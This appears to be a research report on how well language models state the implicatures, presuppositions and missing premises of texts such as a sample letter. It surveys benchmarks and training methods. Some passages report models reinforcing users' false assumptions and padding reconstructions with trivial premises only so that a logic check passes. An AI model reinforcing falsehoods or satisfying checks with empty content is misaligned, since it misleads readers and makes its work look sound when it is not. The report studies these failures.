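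In the damaged graphs, the model caught every duplicate identifier and broken link, 97% of the circles, and 96% of the missing entries in at least one of the three reviews. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). For 6.2% of the correct graphs, its decision differed between reviews of identical input, even though Bąba and Chudziak had set the randomness of its output close to zero. It objected most often to graphs containing an exception, a statement that blocks an argument, because it sometimes mistook the exception for support. An ordinary program made none of these mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with almost three seconds for the model.

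Here too, when faults are rare, most of a judge's objections can be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 reconstructions were flawed and a judge caught nearly all of them, a 9.8% error rate on the other 950 would add about 93 mistaken objections. Roughly two-thirds of the reconstructions it flagged would be sound, and a developer who revised everything it flagged would be changing them unnecessarily.

Bąba and Chudziak tested one model on one collection of small graphs, and the faults were in the graphs' form. They did not measure how well a model answers the harder question of whether a graph matches the meaning of its text. When the same model produced its own graphs, it kept to the permitted values wherever the format listed them. For the type of argument, the format had no list, only an informal instruction to use Walton's schemes. In 24 of the 112 graphs, the model filled in something that wasn't a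 scheme, and no check could catch this because nobody had defined a right answer. A judge told only to score "faithfulness" would also have a vague instruction, since it could be scoring the writer's intention, the letter's words or the likely reaction of readers.

Bąba and Chudziak propose using exact programs for whatever they can settle, models for what remains, and people for the cases that models can't resolve. Programs can check part of a reading aid's output. For example, a program can confirm that the words "will not say" appear in the Mill Street letter, so it will always catch an invented quotation. People, or a judge model whose answers people have compared with their own, should decide whether those words suggest that the council has something to hide.

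## How reliably current models recover unstated content

The second premise of the case for the reading aid is that a model can state unstated content faithfully. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025 that were not trained for this task. The newest of these are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. However, Yi's study of misleading messages included two models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both did well at stating the likely interpretation, but they had a description of the context to help them.

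### What Italian politicians left unsaid

IMPAQTS is a corpus of 1,500 speeches that 150 prominent Italian politicians gave between 1946 and 2023. Three annotators independently marked the passages in each speech that implied something questionable. A fourth expert then checked their work and wrote out what each passage implied. For example, one politician said that Italy did not need another government led by Monti, and that the last thing it needed was "another government that is a slave to the banks". The expert wrote that this implies Monti's government is a slave to the banks.

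These comments are close to what a reading aid should produce. However, the annotators marked only content they thought the speaker had not conveyed in good faith, which is a judgement about the speaker. A reading aid would have to report the implication without that judgement.

Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025), in *They want to pretend not to understand*, drew a benchmark of 31,822 passages from the corpus, 14,932 with an implicature and 16,890 with a presupposition. To find out how much context a reader needs, the researchers had nine linguists read 126 passages with their comments and ask for earlier sentences, one at a time, until they could see where the comment came from. The benchmark therefore includes the four sentences before each passage. Some passages need more, so Paci and colleagues estimated that even a perfect reader would choose the right comment from four options only 91%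 of the time.

On this multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 70%. Three smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 43% and 62%. A program that picked the comment sharing the most wording with the passage scored 64%, so only GPT-4o-mini beat it. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 65% when the wrong comments were about the same topic as the right one.

The harder task was writing the explanation, and only GPT-4o-mini was tested on it. Ten linguists graded 150 of its answers for each of three prompts. With a plain prompt, 21% of the answers were fully correct and 39% were completely wrong. Adding four worked examples made almost no difference. With a longer prompt that explained implicature and presupposition and asked for step-by-step reasoning, 27% were fully correct and 33% were completely wrong. Most of the remaining answers were partly correct or listed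 several interpretations, one of which was right.

These grades are rough, because only one linguist marked each answer. One expert comment says the left-wing government had damaged Italy's image. The model's step-by-step answer blamed politicians in general, and the linguist marked it fully correct. Another comment says the prime minister had wrongly played down low turnout in Emilia-Romagna. The model's plain answer called the prime minister's dismissal of the matter superficial, and the linguist marked it completely wrong. The first answer would leave readers of a reading aid unsure whom the speech blames, but the second would probably help them. A passage can also imply several things, and the model got no credit for finding one that the expert's comment didn't mention. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

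Paci and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the answers, and it marked around 60% of them completely wrong, far more than the linguists did.

Some of the failures may come from missing background knowledge. Someone who heard the speech about Italy's image would have known which party was in government, but the model had only five sentences. Paci and colleagues suggest telling the model who was speaking and when. A reading aid could easily give the model the author and date of a newspaper letter.

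### Why detection is easier than explanation

Systems built for a contest in February 2026 did much better on excerpts from the same corpus, but they had an easier task. Gregori, Paci and Saccone (2026), in *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026*, gave the contestants 2,637 excerpts, about half of which contained questionable implied content. The systems had to detect this content, say whether it was an implicature or a presupposition, and sort the implicatures into three types. Two teams entered. The table gives macro F1 scores:

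| Task | Best contest system | Qwen2.5-7B, with a simple prompt | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect questionable implied content | 0.95 | 0.46 | About 0.50 |
| Tell implicatures from presuppositions | 0.88 | 0.34 | About 0.50 |
| Identify the type of implicature | 0.64 | 0.29 | About 0.33 |

The best systems were trained on examples from the contest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model from 2024, was not, and it did worse than guessing on every task. One team got the top detection score after training a tiny language model, with about 130 million parameters, on the contest's examples. But for the second task, the team only adjusted the prompt instead of training the model, and it labelled every passage an implicature.

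A larger general-purpose model can do better without audio or other help. *Evaluating the abilities of LLMs and SpeechLMs in discovering implicit contents* (Gregori, Paci and Panunzi, 2026) describes a related experiment on the Italian speeches, in which Qwen2.5-72B reached 86.3% accuracy. Models that also received recordings scored lower. Most models did better on presuppositions than on implicatures, although GPT-4o-mini had explained the two about equally well in the 2025 study. The 86.3% comes from marking answers simply right or wrong, so it isn't comparable with the linguists' grades for explanations.

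Detecting that a text implies something is easier than explaining what it implies, because a yes-or-no question has only two answers and a system can give the right one for the wrong reason. In a 2013 speech, Debora Serracchiani said that a plan drawn up by a fishermen's association was sitting in the regional government's drawers, "like many other plans". A detector might answer yes only because it has learned that such complaints usually imply something. To explain the remark, a model has to work out that Serracchiani is accusing the regional government of neglecting the fishermen. Similarly, a perfect detector would flag all three sentences of the Mill Street letter, but readers would still have to work out what the letter implies about the shelter.

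The errors in the contest also suggest that systems rely on individual words. The best system did best on conventional implicatures, which come with particular expressions such as "not even" (an F1 of 0.71). It did less well on particularised implicatures, which depend on the situation (0.63), and worst on generalised ones, which need no special context (0.57). In one generalised example, a politician's remark that "we do not run away from difficulties" hints that somebody else does, though no single word signals the accusation.

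### Reading too much into a text, or too little

Models come close to people on simple implicatures. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) tested 20 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 36 short items with two interpretations each. In one, a student says "I've done some of it" about their homework, which suggests they haven't done all of it. The people chose the intended interpretation 92.1% of the time, and the models had comparable accuracy. Both did better when the speaker meant the words literally.

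On harder cases, models tend to overinterpret what people say. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) placed everyday questions in different situations and asked 12 models what the speaker meant. For example, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", and the likely meaning is "Please close the window." The other four options, which included offering to turn on the heater and actually wanting to know whether the host was cold, would each fit the same question in some other situation.

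On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%. The way Arai and Ren chose these items exaggerates the gap. They kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, so people were bound to score well. They also chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with people about them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

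For a reading aid, the mistakes models make matter more than their exact scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models often attributed hostility to speakers without good evidence, or put too much weight on one detail of the situation. A reading aid with the same tendency might report that the Mill Street writer despises homeless people, when the letter implies only that they are outsiders who shouldn't come before families.

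Arai and Ren tried to correct this by telling models to interpret speakers charitably, ignore irrelevant details, or reason through what the speaker intended. On the full set, these prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, from 41% to 73%. They made little difference to the larger models, so a developer can't rely on such an instruction to make a reading aid fair.

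Models also miss a great deal of unstated content. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini list what 30 short English texts stated and implied. The models wrote each item as a subject, a relationship and an object, then had to challenge their own inferences and discard any that seemed unsupported. People rejected between 3% and 14% of the resulting items, depending on the model and the source of the texts.

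But the same people added many items that the models had left out. For texts about social situations, GPT-4o mini's final lists had a median of 6 items, and people added a median of 16. They often added what must have happened beforehand, what would happen next, or what the people in the text were like. Dozens of students worked on each text, so together they would find more than a single model. Still, only 12.5% of their additions matched anything that GPT-4o mini had suggested and then discarded, so it had never suggested most of the missing items.

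The self-checking step created a different problem by marking too many items as wrong. For the social texts, Mistral marked 22.5% of a sample of its candidate items as wrong, whereas people marked 7% of the same items as wrong. The models also labelled the order of two events in these texts as unclear in a third of cases, whereas people did so in only 7%. A reading aid needs to infer order from sentences like the one about John and Marilyn, which only imply it.

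The two studies gave models different tasks, which may be why their results seem to conflict. DRInQ gives a model strong interpretations to choose from, and the model sometimes chooses one that goes too far. In the experiment by De Santis and colleagues, the models had to produce the inferences themselves and then defend them. A reading aid could make both kinds of error on the same letter by exaggerating the writer's hostility and failing to mention that the shelter is near Mill Street. Asking the model to remove doubtful claims would reduce exaggeration but might lead to more omissions.

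### Noticing what a question takes for granted

Users' questions can contain presuppositions, as the Mill Street letter's closing question does. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models notice these presuppositions by looking at how the models responded to false ones.

*How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) presents EchoMist, a benchmark of questions collected from chatbot conversations and social media. One user asked how far from 5G towers people should live to avoid radiation, which assumes that the towers are dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers of 15 models, and its grades closely matched human ratings on a sample. OpenAI's o1 did best, but 25.8% of its answers still reinforced the false assumption in the question, compared with 37.3% for GPT-4 and 57% for Llama-3.1-70B.

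Ignorance explains only part of these failures, because the models evidently answered many questions without using what they knew about the assumptions behind them. When asked directly whether claims like these were true, Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly 81.8% of the time. Having a model check each question for misinformation before answering helped, improving GPT-4's results by 13.4%.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) varied the wording more systematically, using 1,104 German questions that falsely placed a politician at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%.

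GPT-4o rejected 94% of unlikely false assumptions, in which a politician did something odd such as singing karaoke, but only 74% of plausible ones, which involved ordinary activities such as giving a speech. Readers probably also overlook plausible assumptions more often, so a reading aid would be least reliable where they most needed it. The word that introduced the assumption mattered less. GPT-4o rejected about 90% of false assumptions introduced by verbs such as "stop", the kind of verb used in the Mill Street letter.

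Neither study asked the models to state the assumption, which is what a reading aid has to do. A model that gives advice about living near 5G towers might be able to explain what the question assumes if someone asked. This doesn't require judging whether the assumption is true, so a model can do it even for a rumour that was absent from its training data. That is an advantage because the models in EchoMist did worst on false claims that had emerged in 2025, mostly after their training had ended. Most of the models reinforced more than 70% of these claims.

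The studies suggest that a model won't reliably point out an assumption unless told to look for one. A developer could instruct the reading aid to check every sentence for presuppositions, including those that sound unremarkable.

### Reconstructing an argument with checks

A model doesn't have to get a reconstruction right at the first attempt if something can check it and send it back. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built such a system for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. They wanted to find criticisms that rested on a mistaken premise, so they first had to make every premise explicit. Detailed instructions to a model mostly failed to produce reconstructions that were both valid and faithful. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, work through a loop:

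1. **Draft.** The model reads the criticism and the paper, and writes out the premises and conclusion, including any unstated premises.
2. **Translate into logic.** The model turns each statement into a logical formula.
3. **Check validity.** A solver, an ordinary program, tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If it doesn't, or if the argument is circular, the model receives a message saying so and writes a new draft.
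4. **Translate back.** The model turns the formulae of a valid argument into plain sentences, which makes the logical structure easier to see.
5. **Check faithfulness.** The model compares these sentences with the original criticism. If they don't match it, the model explains why and uses the explanation to write a new draft.
6. **Stop.** The loop ends when a reconstruction passes both checks. After ten rounds it returns the latest draft anyway.

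For the Mill Street letter, the first draft might conclude from the shop closures alone that the shelter should close. The solver would reject this because the conclusion doesn't follow. The next draft might add the premise that anything should close if shops have shut since it opened. That would pass the solver, but it should fail the faithfulness check because the letter doesn't suggest anything so sweeping. A third draft might instead use the premises that the shelter drove out the shops and that a shelter that drives out shops should close. This is valid and much closer to the letter.

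All the system's reconstructions were valid, as the loop was designed to ensure. More importantly, graduate students who worked on AI gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, where 4 meant faithful apart from one or two minor changes. This is much better than GPT-4o-mini's results on the Italian speeches, and suggests that models can reconstruct arguments well when they have enough context and several attempts. The results improved considerably further when Ryu and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet 4.

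Peer reviews are easier to reconstruct than the Mill Street letter, though. Reviewers generally want authors to understand their criticisms, so they state their conclusions and have no reason to keep an accusation deniable. The model also had the paper under review. The students rated reconstructions they had already seen, which makes omissions easy to overlook. The system dealt only with arguments, so the scores don't measure whether the model would notice a loaded word.

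Requiring validity also brings back the trivial premise, "if P, then C". Ryu and colleagues found that their reconstructions often contained conditional premises that were trivially true and only served to make the argument valid. They had people and models rate how trivial each premise was, so that trivial ones would not count towards a criticism's score. The ratings differed somewhat, and weighting the premises by these ratings brought the models' scores little or no closer to the experts'. A reading aid would need a better filter, or readers would have to pick out the useful premises themselves.

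Ryu and colleagues then tested whether eight models could tell which criticisms and questions in the reviews were mistaken. The students had spent 244 hours on the same task, annotating 657 points from reviews of 40 papers. The models agreed only moderately with the students. The highest F1 was 0.48, for GPT-5, and the highest kappa was 0.38, for Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment did not include models designed to reason at length before answering, which might have done better. The students often disagreed among themselves, with a median alpha of 0.49 across groups.

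Experts mostly accepted a model's statements of the premises behind a criticism, but models were far less reliable at judging whether the criticism was correct. Although the two sets of scores are on different scales, this contrast supports leaving judgement to the reader. Listing the premises separately also helped the models judge arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on arguments was 0.14 when it judged each argument as a whole and 0.47 when it judged the premises one by one.

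### Testing generated premises with logic

In ReviewScore, the model writes both the argument and the formulae, so it can keep rewriting them until they pass the solver's check. Feng and Hunter's pipeline, published in March 2026 in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, separates the two jobs. They gave DeepSeek v3.2 a stated premise and a claim, and had it write one, two or three short statements to connect them. A separate parser then turned each sentence into a diagram of who did what, and another program converted the diagrams into logic for a solver.

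A strict solver would treat "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as unrelated statements. Feng and Hunter therefore had the pipeline compare numerical representations of the phrases and treat those that were similar enough as equivalent. This makes the solver more useful for ordinary language, but the solver no longer guarantees strict validity.

They tested the pipeline on two collections. One was the benchmark of *New York Times* comments by Habernal and colleagues. The other consists of pairs of events that need an explanation. In one pair, Jane teaches piano, and Jane spends the morning drinking coffee and reading. The missing link is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the pipeline correctly found that the claim or second event followed, in 250 cases from each collection:

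| Connecting statements | Pairs of events | Arguments from comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28% |
| The collection's own correct premise | 52% | 29% |
| One from DeepSeek | 62% | 48% |
| Two from DeepSeek | 66% | 50% |
| Three from DeepSeek | 72% | 56% |

DeepSeek's statements helped more than the premises that people had written, but this doesn't mean they are better premises, because the scores depend heavily on how the pipeline checks an argument. The pipeline found that half of the second events followed from the first even without a connecting statement, and it failed to recognise most of the arguments from comments even when it had the correct premise. These errors come from the parser, the phrase matching and the solver.

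The instructions to DeepSeek, which were to reason from the premise to the claim without repeating the claim, may also explain part of the improvement. With more steps, the last one can come very close to the claim, and a solver that accepts similar phrases as equivalent may then find a match. For the Mill Street letter, "the shelter is harming the street" would probably bring the solver closer to "the shelter should close" than "the shelter drove out the shops" would, although it is less informative about what the letter implies.

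Feng and Hunter also generated misleading chains of statements, which led to a different conclusion or to none. The pipeline was best at telling these apart from the helpful chains when each chain had three steps. This ability is useful for choosing between candidate premises when the claim is already known, but for the Mill Street letter, a model would first have to choose among the possible conclusions.

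## Training methods and what they can reward

Most of the models in those tests had not been trained to explain what a text implies. Developers have since tried several kinds of training, which differ mainly in whether the right answers come from expert linguists, a larger model, the model being trained or an ordinary program.

### Fine-tuning on experts' explanations

The Italian speeches in IMPAQTS come with experts' notes on what each passage implies, so they can be used for training as well as testing. In *Teaching LLMs to unveil tendentious implicit contents of Italian political communication*, Paci, Gregori and Panunzi (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 25,000 of these passages and kept 6,822 for testing. In the prompt, they marked the relevant words, told the model that these words conveyed something questionable and asked it to make that content explicit.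 The target answer was the expert's note, such as "Those who do not vote are desperate and disillusioned."

Three annotators independently graded 50 answers from each model. For comparison, the researchers used the earlier grades for GPT-4o-mini, which had received a plain prompt and no training for the task. The table gives the share of fully correct answers:

| | Qwen, fine-tuned | Llama, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini |
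|---|---|---|---|
| Presuppositions | 77% | 73% | 17% |
| Implicatures | 29% | 17% | 25% |
| All | 54% | 46% | 22% |

The two kinds of content appear in similar numbers in the training data, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap between them. A better explanation is that presuppositions usually depend on a particular word or construction. A model can learn that "stop doing X" takes for granted that someone has been doing X, and then apply the pattern to any council. No such pattern shows what "Since the night shelter opened" implies. The model has to work out why the writer mentioned the shelter, and the answer depends on the text.

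Training may not have helped with implicatures. The grading scale had a separate mark for answers that contained the right explanation along with other material. GPT-4o-mini received this mark 13 times in 150, and the fine-tuned models never did, because they had learned to write one short sentence. If those answers count as correct, GPT-4o-mini's score on implicatures rises to 35%, above both fine-tuned models. Its score on presuppositions rises only to 25%, so the fine-tuned models' improvement there is much too large for style to explain.

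The comparison has other weaknesses. Each model's sample contained only 24 implicatures, so a single answer moves the score by about four percentage points. Only one linguist graded each of GPT-4o-mini's answers, under a different procedure. No one graded Llama and Qwen before their training, so the scores in the table reflect both the effect of training and differences between the models. Smaller models did worse than GPT-4o-mini on the multiple-choice version of this test, so Llama and Qwen probably started lower, and the comparison may understate what they learned.

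The remaining errors show what the models hadn't learned:

| What the politician said | Expert's note | A fine-tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A dismissive remark about the "so-called innovators" assisting the country | Fake innovators are assisting the country. | The so-called innovators do not really assist the country. |
| A warning against a government based on an improvised majority | The current majority is improvised and unrepresentative. | The majority between Forza Italia and its allies is unproductive. |
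| A boast about keeping an electoral promise, which Italians had forgotten was possible | Previous governments did not keep their promises, but the speaker does. | The Five Star Movement kept its promise. |
| A question about why two years of left-wing government had brought no call to report extortion | The government has made no such call. | The government is not interested in reporting extortion. |

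The second answer names a party that the speaker didn't mention, and the fourth turns a complaint about inaction into a claim about motives. A reading aid that made the same error as the fourth answer on Mill Street might turn "When will it stop putting outsiders before families?" into "The council does not care about families."

Every training prompt also pointed to words that conveyed something questionable, so the models never practised finding such words themselves or reporting that a passage, such as a bus timetable, had none.

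### Training on implied and unsupported claims

A dataset called INLI supplies some of that practice. It extends natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) divides the statements that follow into explicit entailments, which follow from the passage's wording and grammar, and implied entailments, which require a further step, such as drawing on world knowledge or working out why somebody said something. In one of the paper's examples, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies, "I am too tired."

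| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired. | Explicit entailment |
| Sophie would prefer not to attend the party. | Implied entailment |
| The party will take place outside. | Neutral |
| Sophie is excited to attend the party. | Contradiction |

The researchers built the dataset from 10,000 examples in four existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. Google's Gemini-Pro turned each example into a short passage with an implied statement, then altered that statement to produce the other three kinds, giving 40,000 statements in total. In a sample of 200, the majority of annotators agreed with 93.5% of the labels.

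In older inference datasets, only 4–16% of entailments are implied rather than explicit. Havaldar and colleagues examined four of these datasets, and models trained on three of them recognised at least 90% of the explicit entailments in INLI but only 50–53% of the implied ones. After training on INLI, the language model T5-XXL labelled 88.5% of the implied entailments correctly, and the smallest T5 model labelled 73% correctly. GPT-4o, given eight examples in its prompt, labelled 61% correctly.

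The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of text. A model trained on INLI's conversations scored 96.5% on other conversations and 69.5% on passages about social situations. A model trained on the passages scored 91.3% on other passages and 79.6% on conversations. Havaldar and colleagues warn that models may generalise poorly to formal prose, and a political letter differs from both kinds of training text.

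A model trained this way labels existing statements, so it could check a reading aid's output but not produce it. The neutral statements would be especially useful for this, because training on them teaches a model to reject a claim that sounds plausible but has no support in the text, such as "People from the shelter robbed the shops."

INLI's definition of entailment would need to change, though, so that the labels record what a text conveys, whether or not it is true. INLI counts a statement as entailed if it is definitely correct given the passage, which works for a brief story whose narrator the reader trusts. The Mill Street letter conveys that the shelter had something to do with the closures, but that claim could be false even if every sentence in the letter were true. A strict checker would therefore label it neutral and have the reading aid delete it.

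### Training on the reasoning behind an inference

Labels alone don't show a model how to get from the words to their implied meaning. For *Understand the Implication* (2025), Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues assembled about 66,000 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation of the right interpretation and another that led to the wrong one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations. When the researchers asked it to defend wrong interpretations, it mostly still defended the right ones, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of typical misunderstandings instead.

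Three models with one to two billion parameters learned to write an explanation before giving the label. Their accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with training on labels alone, and they also improved on presuppositions, which the training had not covered. Stronger models seem to benefit less. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy on indirect answers rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its accuracy on a broader test of implied meaning fell from 73.4% to 69.8%.

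Their own method needs no human labels and no stronger model. Park and colleagues point out that a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, whereas the right interpretation of a remark depends on the situation, the speaker's goals and what people expect of one another. They therefore made the model its own teacher:

1. The model invents short situations, each with a question about what somebody means and a reference answer.
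2. The same model scores these problems, and the less convincing half is thrown away. In the run with Qwen3-14B, this left 3,000 of 6,000.
3. A special instruction tells the model to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else.
4. The model trains on the resulting explanations with the instruction removed, so that it learns to make the comparison without a reminder.
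5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers the problems again and earns a reward when its own judgement is that the answer matches the reference.

In the Mill Street example, the third step would have the model reason that a writer who only wanted to record the closures had no reason to mention the shelter. Across three benchmarks, the full method raised accuracy by an average of about 5.5 percentage points for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On the broader test, Qwen3-14B improved from 81.7% to 85.8%. Training without the comparison brought it to 84.6%, so most of that gain came from practice on self-made problems.

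The model's judgements of correctness agreed with people's on 80 of 100 examples. Disagreements like the other 20 would lead reinforcement learning to reward some wrong answers and withhold the reward from some right ones. The second step also removes problems that don't require inferring an unstated meaning, so nearly all the situations the model practises on have one. Park and colleagues mainly reduced errors in which the model took words too literally or missed what the speaker meant. A reading aid also has to avoid reading too much into words, so a developer who used this method should test whether the model has begun to find hostility in harmless remarks.

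### Reconstruction as training data

These methods teach a model to interpret single remarks. To teach a model to interpret whole arguments, *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) extended the loop that had reconstructed criticisms in peer reviews. The original loop did badly on everyday arguments. It turned 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalise from particular cases, into deductive ones. Nearly half of its reconstructions contained unnecessary premises, and almost as many misstated a premise.

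The new engine keeps the cycle of drafting, translating into logic and checking, with four additions:

- Before drafting, a model looks for fallacies, so that the engine doesn't force a formally invalid argument into a valid shape.
- The drafting instructions describe different types of argument and how to reconstruct each one.
- The solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
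- The faithfulness check has three parts: whether the premises are accurate, whether any essential ones are missing and whether any are unnecessary.

In one example, a writer argues that society allows contraception, so it should also allow abortion, which likewise prevents the development of a potential human being. The first draft used a general principle about all practices that prevent such development. The checking model flagged that this would also cover abstinence, which the writer hadn't meant. The second draft, which passed, was limited to the claim that if contraception and abortion are alike in this respect, and contraception is allowed, then abortion should be allowed.

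The narrower premise avoids attributing an exaggerated principle to the author, but it is less general than Hitchcock wanted and closer to the trivial "if P, then C". For non-deductive arguments, the engine adds that trivial premise itself, and a model trained on many such examples will probably write more premises like it.

The researchers built Arguinas by running the engine, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, websites and language models. Its reconstructions average about eight premises, roughly 41% of them unstated. Each argument comes with a debate title, such as "This House would ban all animal testing", which makes the conclusion much easier to find than in a text without one, such as a letter to a newspaper.

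To test whether this training improves critical thinking in general, the researchers fine-tuned models on Arguinas and then on each of seven other tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, as accuracy or macro F1 depending on the task. In the middle column, the model had first trained on the Arguinas arguments without their reconstructions.

| Task | Task training only | Arguments first | Reconstructions first |
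|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the quality of arguments | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Say why one argument is more convincing | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Assess arguments from ChangeMyView | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Say whether a conclusion is novel | 52.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Choose the right unstated premise | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Judge a legal argument | 47.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
| Answer logical reading questions | 74.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |

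Five of the seven gains over task training alone were statistically significant. But training on the arguments without the reconstructions produced most of the gain on the logical reading questions. The reconstructions helped most with legal arguments, though that test has only 98 items. Unstated premises were tested with Habernal and colleagues' benchmark of *New York Times* comments, where earlier models had used clues in the wording. On this benchmark, training on another model's free-form analyses scored 90.2, almost as high as training on the reconstructions.

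Several of these tasks involve rating arguments, so the test of reconstruction itself is more relevant to a reading aid. After training on Arguinas, Qwen3-8B produced valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary version and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, when a judge model compared reconstructions of the same argument, it rated the ordinary Qwen's as more faithful than the trained model's in 64% of the cases that were not ties. The trained model started from a version without instruction tuning, which may account for part of this. Even so, the training was far better at teaching a form that the solver accepts than fidelity to the text.

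The engine also removes rhetorical statements as unnecessary premises, so its reconstructions would lose much of the steering that a reading aid has to report. Ryu and colleagues also acknowledge that an argument may have several faithful reconstructions, while fine-tuning trains the model on only one. They suggest reinforcement learning that rewards reconstruction quality, but think a reliable enough evaluator would be hard to build.

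### Rewards that a program can check

The Argunauts project does without such an evaluator by rewarding what a program can verify. It trained Llama-3.1-8B in three phases. *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a million examples, half about arguments and half general. This taught the model Argdown, a notation for arguments, but its score on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test fell from 20.8 to 3.9. *Argunauts Training Phase II* (2025) describes the next phase, which trained the model to prefer correct answers over its own attempts and brought the score back up to 12.9.

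*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) introduced the verifiable rewards and used them on 14 tasks. Four are basic: marking the claims in a text, mapping which claims support or attack which, writing an argument out as premises and a conclusion, and writing it out in logical formulae. Six tasks combine these and require the parts to agree. In the other four, the model builds on an earlier analysis, for example by turning an informal reconstruction into a formal one.

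About 40 checks each return "correct" or "incorrect". They test, for instance, whether the model left the source text unchanged, whether its formulae are well formed, whether the conclusion follows and whether any premise is irrelevant to the proof. In the combined tasks, they also test whether each marked passage corresponds to a statement in the reconstruction. Each failed check produces a specific error message.

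The error messages let the model learn from failed answers. The article explains the method with a sum to which a model has answered "56", "65" and "Yes":

| Instruction | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is 8 × 7? | 56 | 65 |
| What is 8 × 7? Mix up the digits. | 65 | 56 |
| What is 8 × 7? Make sure to give a number. | 65 | Yes |

The second pair shows the model what was wrong with the answer rejected in the first pair. The third pair doesn't need a correct answer, which is useful early in training, when the model may fail every attempt at a task. For example, if the model writes two invalid reconstructions of the Mill Street letter and only one has malformed formulae, the other can still be the preferred answer to an instruction to write well-formed formulae.

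If all its attempts fail, the model also acts as a teacher. It receives a wrong answer and its error message, writes advice for an imaginary student, and revises the answer using that advice. The program checks the revisions. Better revisions are then preferred over the originals, and advice that led to improvements over advice that didn't.

Training ran for 128 rounds of 512 exercises, with harder tasks introduced as the model mastered the skills they depended on. It learned to write informal reconstructions after about 4 rounds and logical ones after about 20. After about 40, it began to produce maps that agreed with its marked-up texts, though less reliably. It never learned to mark up a text and produce a matching logical reconstruction. That failure is discouraging for a reading aid, which has to connect each precise statement to the words that convey it, even if it doesn't need the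 formulae.

The gains didn't carry over to conversation either. In a published chat, the developer gave the model a passage arguing that school uniforms deter crime and make students safer. Its first reply was that the passage had no clearly defined premises and conclusion, so there was no argument to map. When the developer pressed it, the model reconstructed the argument with three premises about bullying and belonging, but left out the crime statistics that fill the first half of the passage. The developer concluded that better scores on the exercises do not directly improve chats, and suggested adding a final round of ordinary instruction tuning.

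This was one conversation with a compressed version of the model, so it is weak evidence about how often such failures occur. The exercises probably also gave clearer instructions than the chat did. But the bad reconstruction points to a gap in the rewards. For informal reconstructions, the checks that the article lists cover the notation, the number of arguments and the format of the data about each inference. None of these would detect wrong premises. One of about 40 additional "virtue scores", which assess quality beyond correctness, measures whether the premises fit the source text.

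### A reward for the reading aid

None of the rewards above covers steering or verdicts. A developer who wanted to reward everything a reading aid does might start with something like this:

R = C + 0.2L − 0.1F − 0.5V

C is the share of an expert's list that the model recovers. L is 1 if the reported premises and the stated facts together imply the reported conclusion, and 0 otherwise. F is the number of false alarms, and V is the number of verdicts. The weights are only illustrative.

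For the Mill Street letter, the expert's list could be the nine items in the table at the start: one conclusion, five missing premises and three steering moves. If the conclusion counts for two points and everything else for one, the total is 10, and each ordinary item adds 0.1 to C. Some possible outputs would then score as follows:

| Output | C | L | F | V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion, four premises, two steering moves, and a false alarm that the writer despises homeless people | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
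| The same, but saying that the letter "wrongly" implies a cause | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
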